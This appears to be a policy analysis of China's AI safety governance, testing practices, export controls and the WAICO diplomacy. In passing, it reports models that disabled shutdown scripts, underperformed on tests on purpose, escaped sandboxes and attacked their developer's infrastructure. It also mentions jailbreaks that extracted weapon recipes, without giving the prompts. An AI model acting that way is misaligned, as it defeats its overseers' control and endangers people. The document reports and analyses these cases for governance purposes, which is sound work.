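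A capability test measures what a model could do, or help someone else do. Testers might have an AI agent try to break into a simulated company network, or check whether novices plan dangerous laboratory work better with the model than with a search engine. A chatbot could answer every question about subversion as the party wishes and still be very good at breaking into a power company's network. Refusals offer even less protection in an open-weight model, because users can train them away.

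China has no mandatory test of dangerous capabilities for developers of frontier models, according to SecurityLab, a Russian technology news site. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* found that Chinese regulators still focused mainly on information security and politically sensitive content. Some state testing is under way. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that CAICT, a research institute under the industry ministry, invited companies to register for its 2026 safety evaluations. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) describes a state-led benchmark for problems such as data leaks and hallucinations, which are not catastrophic risks.

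This may change. In DigiChina's collection of comments on Xi's July speech, Kendra Schaefer predicted more capability testing before release and stricter limits on what Chinese companies could publish.

### The safety framework and its revisions

TC260 has published a new version of its AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024. According to Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar interviewed in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), the first version dealt with risks inside AI systems and in their use. The second added wider effects, such as lost jobs, and the third pays more attention to AI agents. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) saw growing concern in the second version about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models.

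TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) covers concerns well beyond censorship. It frankly describes models that disabled shutdown scripts, deliberately did worse on tests to get a better assessment, and broke out of test environments into real systems. It warns that AI is starting to improve itself, perhaps faster than humans can foresee or control, and calls for research on shared norms for catastrophic risks.

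However, the committee also calls innovation the "first priority" (第一要务) of AI safety governance. Its list of safety risks includes "individual countries" using export controls to cut off supplies of chips and software. An official following the framework could therefore count finding a Chinese chip supplier as safety work.

Wen notes that the framework is not mandatory, though regulators may use it as a benchmark. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* suggests that the CAC has used the annual updates to keep its influence without rushing to write new binding rules.

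China's emergency planning also covers AI safety, but with little detail on frontier risks. Early in 2025, the government included AI safety in high-level plans for public safety and emergencies, according to Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China. TC260 followed with guidelines for responding to AI emergencies, but a later issue of the newsletter reported that they mention frontier risks only briefly. Officials have been quicker to respond to products already in use. When OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, became popular, China's computer emergency team wrote separate guidance for ordinary users, companies, cloud providers and developers, the newsletter reported.

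### The promised AI law

In 2025 it was unclear whether China still planned a single AI law, because the government had changed the wording of its legislative plans. According to the newsletter's summary, Zhang Linghan, lead author of an expert draft, argued that the approach was "evolving, not stalling". Zhang expected China to update many laws, such as the road safety law to cover assisted driving, instead of rushing to pass one new law.

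The government sounded more determined after Xi's July 2026 speech. Two weeks later, the NDRC promised to speed up work on an AI law, Sina reported. On 3 November, NDRC official Wang Ruomeng again promised faster legislation, along with safety standards and ethical norms for the whole life of an AI system. Wang said developers and operators should disclose risks, incidents and vulnerabilities, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. At the same briefing, Wang called on countries to coordinate their vulnerability notices and risk warnings, Sina Finance reported.

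The domestic plan is close to the international message on disclosure. But the NDRC cannot pass a law by itself, and Caixin noted the next day that China still had no unified national law on AI. Wang also promised transition periods and regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can try products under supervision with some allowance for mistakes. If the law eventually requires capability tests before release, it will slow some Chinese companies down, and accepting that delay would be much better evidence of concern than another voluntary framework.

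### How often laboratories publish tests

SemiAnalysis, a Californian research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) and SecurityLab give the main results:

| Finding | Releases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety result for that specific model | 31 | 3.6% |
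| Result available by launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| No published safety result found | 813 | 94.9% |

Results for 16 models appeared only after release, a median of 42 days later. SecurityLab reports that only three documents covered a model's ability to assist with cyberattacks or biological threats.

The count may make Chinese practice look somewhat worse than it is. Companies could have tested models privately, and few developers anywhere published such results in 2021. Counting releases also gives a small model as much weight as a powerful one. A company that released a model in ten sizes and published tests of only the largest would score 10%, although the largest was probably the most dangerous. But SemiAnalysis also found no published results for 93% of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering and are mostly recent. The review covered no American companies, so it does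 not show how far behind Chinese companies are.

Chinese AI developers have made voluntary safety promises more often than they have published test results. Seventeen Chinese companies had endorsed a set of domestic safety commitments by early 2025. Later that year, AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found that none of the Chinese signatories to the 2024 international commitments in Seoul had fulfilled them. Compliance was also uneven among signatories from other countries. The state-backed Shanghai AI Lab did better than the Chinese companies, publishing both a risk framework and the results of its own tests for frontier risks.

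Several companies became more cautious in 2026. In August, Z.ai delayed the open release of its GLM-5.3 model, publicly citing safety. A Concordia AI researcher quoted in ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory doing so. The weights were public by 22 October.

DeepSeek, which had not joined the second round of domestic commitments, published a risk policy on 3 December. It covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and sorts unreleased models into three risk tiers (Liu Xiaojie, *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*, Yicai Global). MiniMax also restricted some abilities in the public version of its M4 model. In the company's own tests, M4 had escaped a sandbox and attacked MiniMax's infrastructure, according to Ma's *Chinese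 AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (2026).

These steps are recent, and the companies decide for themselves whether a model is safe enough. In July, Asia Society's contacts said Chinese laboratories generally treated safety as a compliance matter rather than a research priority of their own. If so, regulators could change the laboratories' behaviour quickly by requiring different tests.

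### How easily safeguards fail

Outsiders can test some safeguards without a company's help. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around refusals. The American models in the comparison complied with 8%. The center is part of the Commerce Department, which has an interest in American models looking better, but the difference is too large to dismiss for that reason.

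An earlier test by the American company Cisco suggests that a developer's nationality is only part of the explanation. In January 2025, its researchers tried 50 harmful prompts on several models. All of them worked on DeepSeek's R1, 96% worked on Meta's Llama 3.1, an American open-weight model, and 26% worked on OpenAI's o1-preview. Developers thus differ widely even within the United States. The test did not cover the models that Chinese companies released in 2026.

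A Chinese state-affiliated think tank also concluded that most of the coding models it tested lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. The think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it considered the danger unlikely in the near term. In May 2026, *AI Safety in China* reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating. The monitoring behind that finding covers developers in several countries, so the problem is not limited to China.

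Chinese scientists do publish research on these subjects. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), an earlier Concordia AI report, counted nearly 15 technical papers a month on frontier AI safety over the previous six months. More recent papers have measured the risk of AI agents copying themselves and proposed safer models for designing proteins. Alibaba has published a report on its alignment methods and on red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave (AI Safety in China).

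### Targets for growth and for safety

Under the "AI+" programme, the government wants more than 70% adoption of AI agents and new smart devices by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. It does not appear to have set a similar target for the share of advanced models that must pass capability tests.

Numbers like these can lead officials to favor fast deployment over careful testing. A city can easily report 70% adoption to Beijing, but it cannot easily prove that delaying an AI system in its hospitals for more testing prevented an accident. Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that after DeepSeek's success in early 2025, China's leaders encouraged local governments to deploy AI faster across critical infrastructure, where mistakes could do the most harm.

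The five-year plan for 2026–2030 also favours experimentation. It calls for exploring sandboxes and "trigger-based" supervision (触发式监管), which presumably means that regulators step in when certain conditions arise (ifeng). At the November briefing, the NDRC promised more detailed "AI+" plans for key industries (Sina News).

Growth and safety need not conflict. Trivium China argues that Beijing cares more about AI's long-term contribution to the economy than about building the most advanced model first, which would explain tighter rules and some willingness to slow releases. A serious accident could make hospitals and factories abandon AI, so Beijing, which wants 90% adoption, has its own reasons to prevent one. But that concern gives it more reason to prevent faulty products than to prepare for rare catastrophes.

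### Claims and practice compared

The table splits privacy into two rows because China treats companies and the state so differently.

| Subject | Message abroad | Practice at home | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control | AI must always stay under human control | Detailed voluntary framework, no mandatory capability tests | Partly matched |
| Openness | Support for open-source AI | Leading developers release open-weight models | Matched |
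| Equal access | Every country has an equal right to develop and use AI | Cheap models for all, but proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies | Partly matched |
| Privacy from companies | Protect personal data | A 2021 law limits what companies may collect and do | Matched |
| Privacy from the state | Protect personal data and respect ethnic diversity | Algorithmic surveillance of minorities | Contradicted |
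| Military use | Caution and human responsibility | No known public rules that limit the army's use of AI | Partly matched |

China's domestic policy matches its international message most clearly on openness. *Red Lines* (2026), an American report that regards Chinese AI as a security threat, counts at least seven Chinese developers that release powerful models with open weights. TC260 acknowledges the risks of open models, since users can remove their safeguards and developers cannot repair every copy. *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported in July that some analysts expected tighter rules as Chinese models improved.

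Those rules began to appear in October, when two ministries proposed export controls on AI tools for cyber operations. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that the controls would ban exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for finding software flaws. These limits are sensible for safety but awkward for a government that condemns other countries' technology controls. MiniMax likewise plans to offer M4's restricted abilities only to approved research institutions in China.

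On privacy, the state's own conduct contradicts its message. IAPP reports that Chinese regulators are drafting rules to stop banks and insurers from training AI on personal information. Yet Yaqiu Wang cites ASPI research showing that China uses language models for minority languages to deepen its surveillance of ethnic minorities. A few months before that research appeared, China joined a BRICS statement calling for respect for ethnic diversity and less bias in AI.

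Whether domestic policy matches the international message is least certain for military use. China has accepted some statements on human control of weapons and refused others. The army keeps its own rules secret, so it may have strict internal limits or hardly any.

### Why a gap need not mean insincerity

An international promise can come before a domestic rule, as Xi's 2023 initiative came before TC260's safety framework. Officials who want stricter rules can quote Xi's statements to foreign audiences, which colleagues will find hard to oppose. The NDRC's promise to speed up AI legislation, made two weeks after Xi's speech, may be another example.

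This explanation becomes less convincing with time. The CAC issued binding rules on generative AI less than eight months after ChatGPT's release. Three years after the 2023 initiative, China still has no binding test for dangerous capabilities. Such tests are harder to design than lists of forbidden questions, but the difference in speed suggests that controlling content was more urgent.

A government can also sincerely want a shared rule that it will not adopt alone. Suppose capability tests delay every new model by two months. If only Chinese companies have to test, they fall two months further behind their American rivals, but the gap stays the same if both countries require tests. China's lack of a testing rule at home would then be weak evidence that it would reject one in an agreement.

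American policy has a similar gap. The United States wants its dialogue with China to cover checks on advanced models before release, but its own June 2026 order on testing is voluntary and incomplete, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. *Stride Toward the Measurable AI Governance* (2025), from Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, describes both the United States and the European Union as loosening regulation to encourage development, and finds spending on safety severely inadequate worldwide. The EU still requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them for serious risks, so a government can adopt such a rule before its rivals do.

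## How China's technical position shapes its diplomacy

A country's competitive position affects how easily it can accept a safety rule that delays new models. By one Chinese scientist's estimate, Chinese models were years behind American ones in 2023. By late 2026, the best public Chinese models were a few months behind. If China's aims depend on its technical position, its diplomacy should have changed over those three years.

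### Where China stood in late 2026

Several organizations measured the American lead in public models during 2026. CAISI, the American evaluator, found that DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed the US frontier by eight months (Digital Watch, *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*). A British evaluation found that Kimi K3 trailed frontier US models by a wide margin (The Decoder, *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*). Mozilla estimated that China's open-weight models were four months behind (Tom's Hardware, *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (China Daily, 2026) gives the gap in percentages.

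| Estimate | Date | American lead |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford AI Index | March 2026 | 2.7% |
| US government test of DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | About 8 months |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | May 2026 | About 9% |
| UK AI Security Institute, open models | By July 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Mozilla, Chinese open-weight models | September 2026 | 4 months |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | Early October 2026 | About 3% |

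Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University gave a smaller estimate of two to three months, down from two to three years before DeepSeek's breakthrough. The estimates differ because they use different tests. Bloomberg put the gap at about 15% early in the year, while Stanford put it at 2.7% in March. Percentages can also make a lead look small. If one model answers 97% of questions correctly and another 94%, they are three points apart, but the second makes twice as many mistakes.

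All of these figures compare public models, but laboratories in both countries also have unreleased ones. In a hypothetical example, Chinese public models are four months behind American ones, American companies wait five months to release a new model, and Chinese companies wait one. The gap between the laboratories' best models is then 4 + 5 − 1 = 8 months, twice the public gap. Nobody outside the companies knows the real delays, so a government that relies on public rankings could easily misjudge who is ahead and by how much.

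Computing power is China's clearest weakness. Yu Xiaohui, a former head of the state research institute CAICT, told China Daily that Chinese AI chips often use different software systems, so developers lose time adapting their models. China's total computing power is hard to measure, partly because its companies also rent American chips in data centres abroad. An American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for such access on a large scale. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot AI, a leading Beijing developer, expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing.

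Chinese companies also depend on American models for distillation, which means training a model on answers from a more capable one. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports that Reuters found increasingly sophisticated use of American models' output in more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. Z.ai missed its November date for GLM-5.5, its next flagship, partly because of better American safeguards against distillation, and the chip rule could delay the model into 2027.

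China does best on adoption. In March, Hugging Face hosted over 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission. In the 30 days to 7 October, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the most-used model on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. These numbers somewhat overstate the adoption of Chinese models, because many derived models are abandoned experiments and OpenRouter handles only part of the world's AI use.

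### Two predictions about catching up

One prediction is that China will lose interest in limits on AI development as it catches up with the United States. Suppose the United States leads by six months and both countries agree to build nothing more capable than today's best American model. Chinese companies could then erase the American lead by improving their models for six months until they reached the ceiling. If the lead were two months, China would make up only two months under the same agreement, and if China were ahead, it would give up its own lead by agreeing. This argument does not apply to an immediate halt by everyone, which would make the American lead permanent.

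American supporters of a slowdown worry about this effect. In the LessWrong post *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) ask what would happen to the gap between American and Chinese models if American companies slowed down without a deal with China. They separate the abilities that China develops with its own computers, data and talent from those it gets from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips and other routes. The more China relies on American models, the less it gains when American companies stop improving them, because it has less to copy.

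Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group makes the opposite prediction in DigiChina's July collection. Lu argues that when Chinese models lagged, officials saw the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem and thought regulating applications was enough. Now that Chinese models are approaching the frontier, Lu thinks Beijing recognizes that "credible global leadership requires engaging with shared international concerns". Lu adds that China also has a commercial reason to engage, because it needs to reassure people in the markets where its models compete with American ones.

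A state near the frontier also faces the dangers more directly. When only American laboratories could build an agent that escaped from its test environment, China could treat such escapes as an American problem. They became China's problem too when MiniMax's M4 attacked the company's own infrastructure in a test.

### What changed between 2023 and 2026

Chinese official language has moved in the direction Lu describes. The 2023 initiative called for human control and testing based on risk level. By the end of 2026, Xi had spoken publicly about loss of control, the government's technical committee had described models that disabled shutdown scripts, and China had agreed to a channel with the United States for AI incidents.

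The record fits the idea of fading interest in restraint less well, mainly because China showed so little interest in limiting the most advanced models to begin with. A purely competitive government might have proposed a ceiling on such models in 2023, since it would have constrained American companies for years before it affected Chinese ones. China's initiative did not propose one. Chinese diplomats may have thought the United States would never accept a ceiling, or that it would also limit China later.

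A serious alternative to Lu's explanation is that AI became more capable everywhere in those three years. Chinese leaders might have grown more worried even if their companies had stayed two years behind, because escaped agents can attack Chinese networks no matter who built them. The new American restrictions may help show which explanation is right. If Chinese laboratories fall further behind in 2027 and officials keep talking about loss of control, the danger itself is probably the main cause of their concern.

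A government that feared accidents in its own laboratories would want binding tests, while one that wanted credibility abroad could achieve much through speeches and voluntary frameworks. China has so far taken the second approach, so a wish for credibility explains its conduct better than fear of accidents does. Lu notes that China still imposes only "modest requirements on foundation models" and leaves open whether the change in tone will lead to action.

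### When rising powers pay for institutions

Kastner, Pearson and Rector, three American political scientists, offer a more general theory in *Invest, Hold Up, or Accept?* (2016) and a later book, *China's Strategic Multilateralism*. They ask why China helps build some international arrangements, obstructs others and leaves established powers to maintain still others. They look to China's bargaining position on each issue for the explanation, rather than to its character or to what its diplomats learn from others, as Johnston does.

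The Graduate Institute Library's *E-book of the Week* (2020) explains that the theory has two variables. The first is the balance of outside options, meaning how well the rising power would do without the arrangement compared with how well the established powers would. The second is whether others see the rising power's contribution as indispensable. A rising power with poor outside options invests in the arrangement. If its outside options are good and others think they can manage without it, it accepts the arrangement and leaves the contributions to them. If its outside options are good and others think they need it, it can hold up cooperation until they offer better terms.

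A simple formula shows why outside options matter:

most a state will contribute = value with the arrangement − value without it

Suppose an agreement on AI safety is worth 10 to China and no agreement is worth 4. China would then contribute up to 6 to an agreement. If better models raise the value of no agreement to 8, it would contribute at most 2. But if its leaders come to fear a disastrous accident in an unregulated race, no agreement might be worth only 1, and China would contribute up to 9.

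Lu's prediction and its opposite therefore rest on different assumptions about whether catching up makes having no agreement better or worse for China. Stronger models improve China's position in a race but also make the race more dangerous. The answer depends on which effect Chinese leaders think is larger.

The book's case studies contain precedents for both. Its chapter titles describe China moving from accepting to holding up in global finance, and from holding up to investing on climate change. No climate agreement could work well without China, the largest emitter, so on this theory China probably changed course because having no agreement had come to look worse. If its leaders come to see AI accidents the way they came to see climate change, their AI policy could change in the same way.

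The theory predicts that China will invest in its own body for shaping AI rules and standards, because its alternatives are poor. It has no seat in the G7 or the OECD, and the United States resists a central role for the UN. China has founded such a body, WAICO. The theory also predicts that China will hold out for concessions in negotiations over a safety agreement. Such an agreement needs China's participation, because China has most of the leading laboratories outside the United States, and China's improving models make it less dependent on a deal. China has agreed to talk and to build a channel but has accepted no limits on its models. This roughly fits the prediction, although the United States has not accepted limits either.

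Nobody can observe how Chinese leaders value a world without an agreement, so an analyst can explain almost any decision after the fact by assuming that they thought their alternatives were good or bad. This weakens the theory, which would be more convincing if someone used it before the dialogue produces a result to predict what China will demand.

### Kimi K3 and the appeal of strong models

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, the day 29 states signed the WAICO agreement and the day before Xi's speech. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers it learned during training, and the company promised to publish them by 27 July. Moonshot acknowledged that K3 trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 465*. GPT-5.6 Sol was only seven days older than K3 and Fable 5 only 37, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US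 Frontier?*. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* reports that Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute concluded that China had caught up.

This conclusion was too strong. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by the British and American government institutes, found K3 "significantly below" the newest frontier models at cyber tasks. Clark also noticed some brittleness and suspected that Moonshot had tuned the model to well-known benchmarks. K3 was excellent for an open model, but launch dates make the gap between it and the frontier models look smaller than it was.

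DigiChina called Moonshot's model release "seemingly coordinated" with the conference. Officials may have encouraged it, but Moonshot would have wanted the publicity anyway. Samm Sacks found the company's stand at the conference fairly bare, with staff offering free use of the model to people who followed Moonshot on social media. A government would not usually present the centrepiece of a diplomatic campaign this way.

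Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) argues that China's attempt to lead AI governance would "lack traction" without models that people around the world want to use. Kimi K3 ranked third on the Vals Index, a comparison of leading models, and was much cheaper to run than its American rivals. On this view, a government that relies on Chinese models has more reason to care about the rules China proposes for them.

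The dates support only a weaker version of the claim. Governments that signed on 16 July must have decided to do so before they could try K3, so the model could have influenced only later signatories. More than 140 countries co-sponsored China's UN resolution in 2024, six months before DeepSeek's breakthrough made Chinese models famous. But co-sponsoring a non-binding text is easy, and earlier models such as Qwen may have influenced WAICO's founders.

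Good models probably matter more after governments join. China's promise to help a ministry build its own AI services would be worth little if the free models were poor. Widely used models could also spread Chinese standards without a vote, as Liu Shaoshan hopes.

### Possible limits on exporting model weights

In early July 2026, Reuters reported that China's Ministry of Commerce had met with leading AI companies to discuss restricting foreign access to their most advanced models. *China mulls limiting foreign access to advanced AI models* (Nusca, 2026) reports that the discussions covered open, closed and unreleased models. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* described the options at that stage as ranging from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China.

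The proposal that followed was much milder. On 16 October, the commerce and science ministries published a draft list of controlled technologies, 23 of them related to AI, and asked for comments by 15 November (MOFCOM, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号*, 2026). Companies had to start registering exports of these technologies immediately. The draft excludes technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers.

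Xinhua's report of the ministry's explanation shows how the rules would treat different ways of taking a model abroad:

| Way of reaching foreign users | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Access through a website, app or API, which lets other software use a model remotely | Outside the controls on model technology |
| Publishing AI technology as open source | Automatic licence, usually granted on application |
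| Running a restricted model on the company's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence available |
| Installing a restricted model on other servers abroad | Ordinary export controls |

On 22 October, a state-media account announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them overseas, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). So China has not closed its models to foreigners, but the draft would require licences for future open releases of controlled technology, and the government could stop granting them. A foreign government planning to rely on the next Qwen model would have to consider that risk.

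The ministry says the controls will prevent misuse, and it repeats Xi's phrase about "inherent and secondary risks" in its full answers to reporters. Parts of the draft fit that purpose well, such as the proposed ban on exporting technology that generates malicious code. Even the exemption for websites and APIs can make sense for safety, since a company can monitor remote users and block dangerous requests but cannot do either once someone has downloaded the model.

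That exemption would also suit a government that wanted customers. If future limits on weights became strict, foreigners would have to rent access to Chinese models instead of running their own copies, and would lose their easiest protection against lock-in. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) describes the proposal as a way to limit transfers of technology that China considers vital to its competition with Washington.

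China's treatment of WAICO members is better evidence that it wants influence. The ministry promises them "more convenience and support" (更多便利和支持) for technology exports needed for capacity building, technology sharing and joint rule-making. Joining WAICO does not make a dangerous technology safer in a member country, but the preference makes sense as a way to reward members and encourage others to join. It also weakens China's complaint about exclusive groups, although any country can apply to WAICO.

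Chatham House warns that stricter limits on access to its models would hurt China's diplomacy, because free access to capable models is one of the most attractive things it offers. Accepting that loss to keep a demonstrably dangerous model from spreading would be credible evidence that China is concerned about safety. But if China restricted ordinary models just as they overtook American ones, it would more likely be because it had supported openness mainly while it was behind.

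### American chip controls and fair access

Chinese officials present access to AI as a matter of justice for poorer countries, but China has its own reasons to want fewer restrictions. In July, Xi objected to "overstretching" national security, a remark that The Decoder's *China's new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization is President Xi's clearest play* called a "thinly veiled shot" at American export controls.

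China's demand for fair access combines two problems. In most low-income countries, hospitals and universities lack AI computing because they can't afford the chips or the electricity. Chinese companies such as Moonshot and Z.ai have engineers and investors, so American licensing rules are a much larger obstacle for them than cost. A principle that no country should block another's technology would help both groups, but Chinese companies would benefit first. Making the principle universal also lets China present its dispute with Washington as a cause many governments share.

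Chip controls may have strengthened China's commitment to open models. IAPP's *China promotes AI sovereignty and open models* argues that China lacks the computing power to serve the world from its own data centres. When China publishes a model's weights, foreign users supply and pay for the computers that run it. If this is right, plentiful chips would make it easier for Chinese companies to keep their models closed and sell access, so China might not keep its promise of openness if the controls it objects to were lifted.

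US chip export controls cannot explain everything China asks for. If China wanted only chips, it would have little need to promise training places or regional centres, and many developing countries made similar complaints about exclusion from technology long before the first AI chip controls of 2022. China's commerce ministry also defends the country's own draft export controls by pointing out that all major economies have them, an argument the United States could also make.

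If China holds out in safety talks with the United States, chips are the obvious concession for it to seek. Neither government has announced such an offer, and the American rule on overseas computing took effect on the day Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen. A Chinese proposal to accept capability tests in return for chips would show that China was willing to trade some control over its laboratories for computing power. It would be weaker evidence of how much China feared the models, because a government that thought the tests were pointless might still accept them for enough chips.

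## Whether self-interested motives make engagement worthless

If China accepted capability tests only to get American chips, its laboratories would still have to run the tests. A government that mainly wants fewer AI accidents might therefore care much more about what China does than about why. Critics of engagement reply that a partner's reasons for signing an agreement affect what it does afterwards.

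### Agreements between enemies

*Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), by the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin, made the classic argument for cooperating with a rival. It argued that the United States and the Soviet Union were enemies but both wanted to avoid a nuclear war, and that this shared interest was enough for useful agreements. The two sides didn't have to trust each other, but each had to prefer keeping an agreement to breaking it and be able to detect cheating.

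A simple formula combines the two conditions:

a state complies if: gain from cheating < chance of being caught × loss if caught

Suppose two governments ban models above a certain capability. Secretly training one is worth 6 to either government, and getting caught means a loss of 10, because the other side then resumes its own work. Each will comply if it thinks the chance of being caught is above 60%. Motives can affect this decision only by changing those numbers. A government that feared the banned model, for example, would gain less from building it in secret.

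The history of a 1974 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union shows how much detection matters. The treaty capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, but neither country ratified it for 16 years, largely because Washington doubted that it could measure Soviet explosions accurately. In 1988 they held a Joint Verification Experiment, in which each side measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. The Americans preferred to put a cable in a hole near the bomb and calculate the size of the explosion from how fast the shock wave crushed and shortened the cable. The two governments agreed on new verification rules in 1990, and the treaty came into force that December. The Cold War was ending by then, so better measurement was probably not the only reason they ratified it.

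*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) cites the experiment as a precedent for AI. The paper describes several reasons why rivals cooperate on strategic technology, none of which requires goodwill. Some dangers cross borders, some misunderstandings could start a war, and some projects, such as the International Space Station, cost too much for one country.

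### Calls to engage

A 2025 *Nature* editorial, *China is leading the world on AI governance*, urged other countries to work with China. It said that establishing WAICO was "in all countries' interests" and that governments "should get on board". It also noted that the United States had no national AI regulations and expected companies to police themselves. *China pushes global leadership on AI governance*, a short Digital Watch summary of the same case, suggested that a framework like the one for nuclear oversight could help governments verify compliance.

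The editorial appeared months before WAICO was founded, when *Nature*'s editors could still expect a body that would coordinate regulation. WAICO as founded has no known inspectors or regulatory powers, so Schelling and Halperin's argument is a stronger case for the kind of organization the editors hoped for than for the one China has built so far.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent defended the dialogue with China on grounds much closer to theirs. In his November speech, as The Straits Times reported, he warned Americans to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the countries and said that "our interests will not always coincide". He still wanted dialogue to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings. Tsinghua CISS's *Beyond the AI race* makes a Chinese version of the argument, calling for crisis communication and joint work on evaluating risks "even amid strategic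 competition".

Sihao Huang, then a doctoral student at Oxford, had made a similar case in 2023. Huang advised democracies to cooperate with China issue by issue, as they had on climate change and nuclear weapons, without being naive about its motives.

### What engagement can cost

Alex Colville of the China Media Project replied directly to the *Nature* editorial. Colville and colleagues had got DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max to give recipes for fentanyl and anthrax, using a simple trick that had worked on ChatGPT three years earlier. Colville asked why a country with so much AI regulation had not fixed such a basic problem. One possible answer comes from an official expert's commentary on China's AI safety framework, which described the framework as a way to win international trust so that Chinese AI could expand globally. Colville expects "China first, not safety first" when safety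 and national development conflict.

Colville's argument points to a weakness in the interest-based theory. An agreement makes a country safer only if it works, but a government that wants prestige gets most of its benefit from signing. Such a government has little reason to spend money on compliance and will prefer declarations that nobody can check. Huang gives the example of China's 2021 endorsement of a UNESCO declaration that called for an end to mass surveillance, a pledge that would have banned some of China's own uses of AI.

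Foreign partners also give China legitimacy, which it keeps even if WAICO achieves nothing. The day after the WAICO signing, Xinhua quoted praise from the UN Secretary-General and from Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, who thought the organization could become a leading international institution. A contributor to the CEIAS collection was particularly worried that Serbia, a European state, was "lending early legitimacy" to an organization that the contributor thinks China built to normalize an alternative to rights-based governance.

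Engagement can also move talks to a forum that favours the host. Chatham House describes China's strategy as wooing Global South countries and using their influence to help set norms. A text that governments accept in Shanghai because it is harmless could become the starting point for negotiations elsewhere. *Beyond the AI arms race* (Turobov, 2026) warns that "every joint statement creates precedent". It cites the OECD's AI principles, which were non-binding in 2019 and had become a baseline for national strategies by 2024.

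Technical cooperation has further dangers. Bucknall and colleagues list four:

- Safety research may make AI more capable everywhere.
- It may help a rival more than it helps the country that shares it.
- It may expose secrets about other things. For example, a joint study of how AI could attack power grids might reveal where a grid is weak.
- It may give a hostile partner a chance to do harm, such as by hiding a flaw in a jointly built inspection tool so that the tool reports compliance when there is none.

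Participants can also use talks to gain time. China carried out its last nuclear tests while it was negotiating the test ban. It could similarly discuss limits on AI while its laboratories finished the models those limits would forbid, and American companies could do the same.

Some critics conclude that other countries should oppose China's efforts or build alternatives. The Strategist argues that democracies "cannot afford" for China to succeed in exporting its AI the way it has exported 5G equipment and drones. The US State Department went further in its draft letter to partner countries. *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the department planned to exclude countries from the US-led coalition if they also joined China's framework, and hoped to deprive China of resources for developing the most advanced AI.

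Few of these critics want to stop talking to China altogether. Colville writes that China "has to be at the table" but doubts that it should sit at the head of it. The United States agreed to its own AI dialogue with China a month after Reuters reported on the letter. Washington therefore seems to be dealing with Beijing directly while discouraging other governments from joining Beijing's organization, WAICO. Its efforts to discourage them have had limited success. *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* reported that WAICO had grown to 38 members by mid-August.

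### A calculation

An example with invented numbers shows how these costs affect the decision. Suppose a successful agreement is worth 10 to a government and a betrayal costs it 4. Engagement also lends the partner legitimacy, which costs 1 whatever happens. If *p* is the chance that the partner complies, the expected value is:

10*p* − 4(1 − *p*) − 1 = 14*p* − 5

Engagement is worthwhile if its expected value is above zero, which requires a chance of compliance (*p*) above 5/14, or 36%. A government can thus gain from dealing with a partner that will probably cheat. If verification catches cheating early and reduces the loss from betrayal to 1, the expected value becomes 11*p* − 2, and the threshold falls to 18%.

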